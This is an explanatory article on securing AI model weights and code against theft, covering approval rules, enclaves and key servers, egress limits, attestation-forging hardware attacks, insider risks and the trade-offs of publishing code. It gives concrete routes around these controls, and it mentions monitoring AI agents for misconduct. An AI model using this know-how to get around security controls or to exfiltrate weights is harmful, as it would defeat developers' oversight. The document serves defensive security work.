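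One safeguard is two-person approval, which means nobody can access the weights alone. An attacker with one stolen account would also need to persuade or compromise a second person. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described temporary access, kept as narrow as possible, that required a physical security device, a stated reason and an employee's approval. Anthropic aimed to leave no account with permanent, powerful access to the weights. The plans also included fake model weights as bait, which would set off an alarm if anyone opened them.

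Another control limits which programs can run. Anthropic allows only approved programs on employees' computers, which should stop most malware like the kind that spread from TanStack. In the loader design, the part that controls the AI chips accepts a program only if an automated build server has signed it. That server is supposed to sign only code that several engineers have reviewed. Someone who only proposed a change, as Hacktron did at OpenAI, would not have a signature for it.

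Separate credentials limit what an attacker can access by stealing one of them. If the key server gives the key that decrypts the model weights only to an approved enclave, researchers never need a copy on their laptops. But an attacker who can change the key server's rules could still get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's main cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits one rule to gain permission to decrypt them without the enclave.

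A developer can avoid this by running its own key server, but building and securing one is difficult. For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for the key to be created and kept inside an enclave.

#### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework whose current version took effect on July 8, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone.

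The October roadmap sets more specific goals, though the policy calls such goals public targets and "not hard commitments". By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats. By July 1, it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about how much isolation is practical. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and reported that it had started using some of the necessary controls. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's published measures include requiring several people to approve infrastructure changes and limiting network traffic.

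### How long a theft would take

If an attacker gets past all of these controls and can read the weights, an egress limit can still slow the theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits of this kind in place. It didn't announce the rate, but 1 megabyte a second is a convenient figure for working out the effect:

2,000,000 megabytes of weights ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

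5,000 megabytes of code ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

| Item | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | About 23 days |
| The same weights, rounded to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | About 6 days |
| A large company's code with some of its history | 5 gigabytes | 83 minutes |
| One training pipeline | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
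| A compact insight of ten lines | 400 bytes | No noticeable time |

The limit gives defenders more than three weeks to notice a theft of the weights but less than 90 minutes to notice a theft of the code.

The theft could also take less than 23 days. A thief could round the weights before sending them, as developers do to save memory, which would leave less data to send but make the model slightly worse. If the limit applied separately to ten exits from the network, a thief who controlled all ten could finish in a little over two days. Such a limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or hiding data in the weights of a model that the developer releases.

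The delay helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's uploads, though those files were far smaller than a large model. Anthropic says its security systems can use unusual traffic to detect and block a possible theft. It expects to eventually set the limits low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had "significantly compromised" its other systems.

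Egress limits can't protect insights the way they protect weights, but restricting who can read those insights can help. Anthropic's 2024 plans included separate permissions for different roles, covering training techniques and settings as well as weights. Publishing code does the opposite, but Apple can let outsiders examine PCC's serving software because the software's value to Apple doesn't depend on keeping it secret from competitors.

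### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Enclaves are designed to keep out other software, but someone with physical access to the machine may be able to get around them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and motherboard and records the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory.

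Intel's and AMD's processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address the same way. The researchers used the repeated patterns to work out secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The researchers also used forged attestations to defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. Weeks earlier, another team had published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to break Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory.

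This is serious for the weight-protection design because the key server uses attestations to determine which machines get the weight key. If it accepted a forged attestation, it would send the key to the attacker, who could then decrypt a stolen copy of the weight file on an ordinary computer, where none of the enclave's rules apply.

The attacker has to get a device into a server, but may not need to enter the developer's data centre to do it. If the key server accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate an approved machine. The usual reply, that a remote intruder can't install the device, may therefore not hold. Intel and AMD don't count such physical attacks among those their protections are meant to stop.

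Apple's arrangement with Google has two defences that should make this harder. Apple keeps a permanent, checkable list of every Google machine that belongs to PCC, so a server bought elsewhere shouldn't qualify. The attacker would also have to forge evidence from more than one vendor's hardware. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and that it also applies its rules on publication and administrator access to the software outside the enclave.

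Anthropic's loader design depends on physical security. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so it would rely on its computing suppliers to protect their buildings and the software that separates customers' programs. In October 2026 it added physical security at data centres to its roadmap because it was building more of its own. It also admitted that its work on isolated environments had not focused on the corresponding physical protections.

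The attacks matter most when the attacker controls the site where the hardware is kept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers could use enclaves to install a model on a customer's machines without sharing the weights. A dishonest customer would have months to work on the hardware in private, with no guards to get past. A developer worried about theft should probably keep its most valuable models off customers' machines, even inside an enclave.

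### Flaws in approved code

An attestation proves that a server is running the approved program, including any mistakes in it. If the program mishandles an unusual request, an outsider might be able to run code inside the enclave, where the weights are decrypted. The server would still produce correct attestations, because it did start the approved program.

The flaws found in vLLM, Ollama and other serving software in 2026 show how likely such mistakes are in large programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend putting as little as possible in the enclave and removing every dependency it doesn't need. Anthropic's small loader follows this advice. PCC can't be as small because it runs a whole operating system. But Apple wrote its request-handling software in a language that prevents many memory errors, and separated the process that first reads a request from the rest of the system.

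After fixing a flaw, the developer also has to tell the key server to refuse each retired version of the program. Otherwise, an attacker could start an outdated enclave, whose signature and attestation are both genuine, let it obtain the key, and exploit the old flaw.

### Insiders who approve changes

Two-person approval can fail even when the code has no flaws. Two employees might collude, or one might approve a colleague's change without understanding it. A single attacker can also use two stolen accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October 2026.

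Requiring a physical security device for each approval would make the LiteLLM attack much harder, because a stolen token would no longer be enough. It wouldn't stop an employee who had a device and was willing to help a thief. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working under a state's influence. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

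Anthropic now recommends much stricter limits for companies whose AI could automate research. It says that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access should not be able to cause a catastrophe, and that the restrictions should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally either. Its plan to have AI search development records covers misconduct by AI systems as well as people, because AI agents also work on its code.

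A public log also helps protect against insiders. In PCC, two dishonest engineers could approve a harmful release, but users' devices would accept it only after it appeared in the log, and outsiders could examine it no more than 90 days later. Weights have no comparable protection if the developer runs its own key server and keeps its approvals private, because only its own staff can then check those approvals.

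### Who gains from published code

Published code helps attackers as well as reviewers. An attacker can run the software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute on a Mac and look for flaws for months without sending Apple's servers any suspicious requests.

Apple tries to get honest researchers to find the flaws first. It pays up to $1 million for a way to run code on PCC remotely, 9to5Mac reported. That is a strong incentive for an independent researcher, but the strongest attackers RAND considers have up to $1 billion for a single operation and could pay more for the same flaw. Publishing the code therefore helps most against ordinary mistakes and dishonest changes by the operator, and probably less against a state that finds a flaw and keeps it secret.

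Still, in 2024 Apple promised to publish every production release, and two years later it made the same promise for the Google version. It evidently thinks the benefit to users' trust is worth the help that publication gives attackers. Apple restricts its source code more tightly. Techstrong IT reported that the company published only some components, under a limited-use licence. Those include the software that creates attestations and the filter that controls which logs can leave a server, two of the parts that outsiders most need to check.

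Anthropic publishes less about its defences. It removed some details from its public roadmap, partly to protect sensitive intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.
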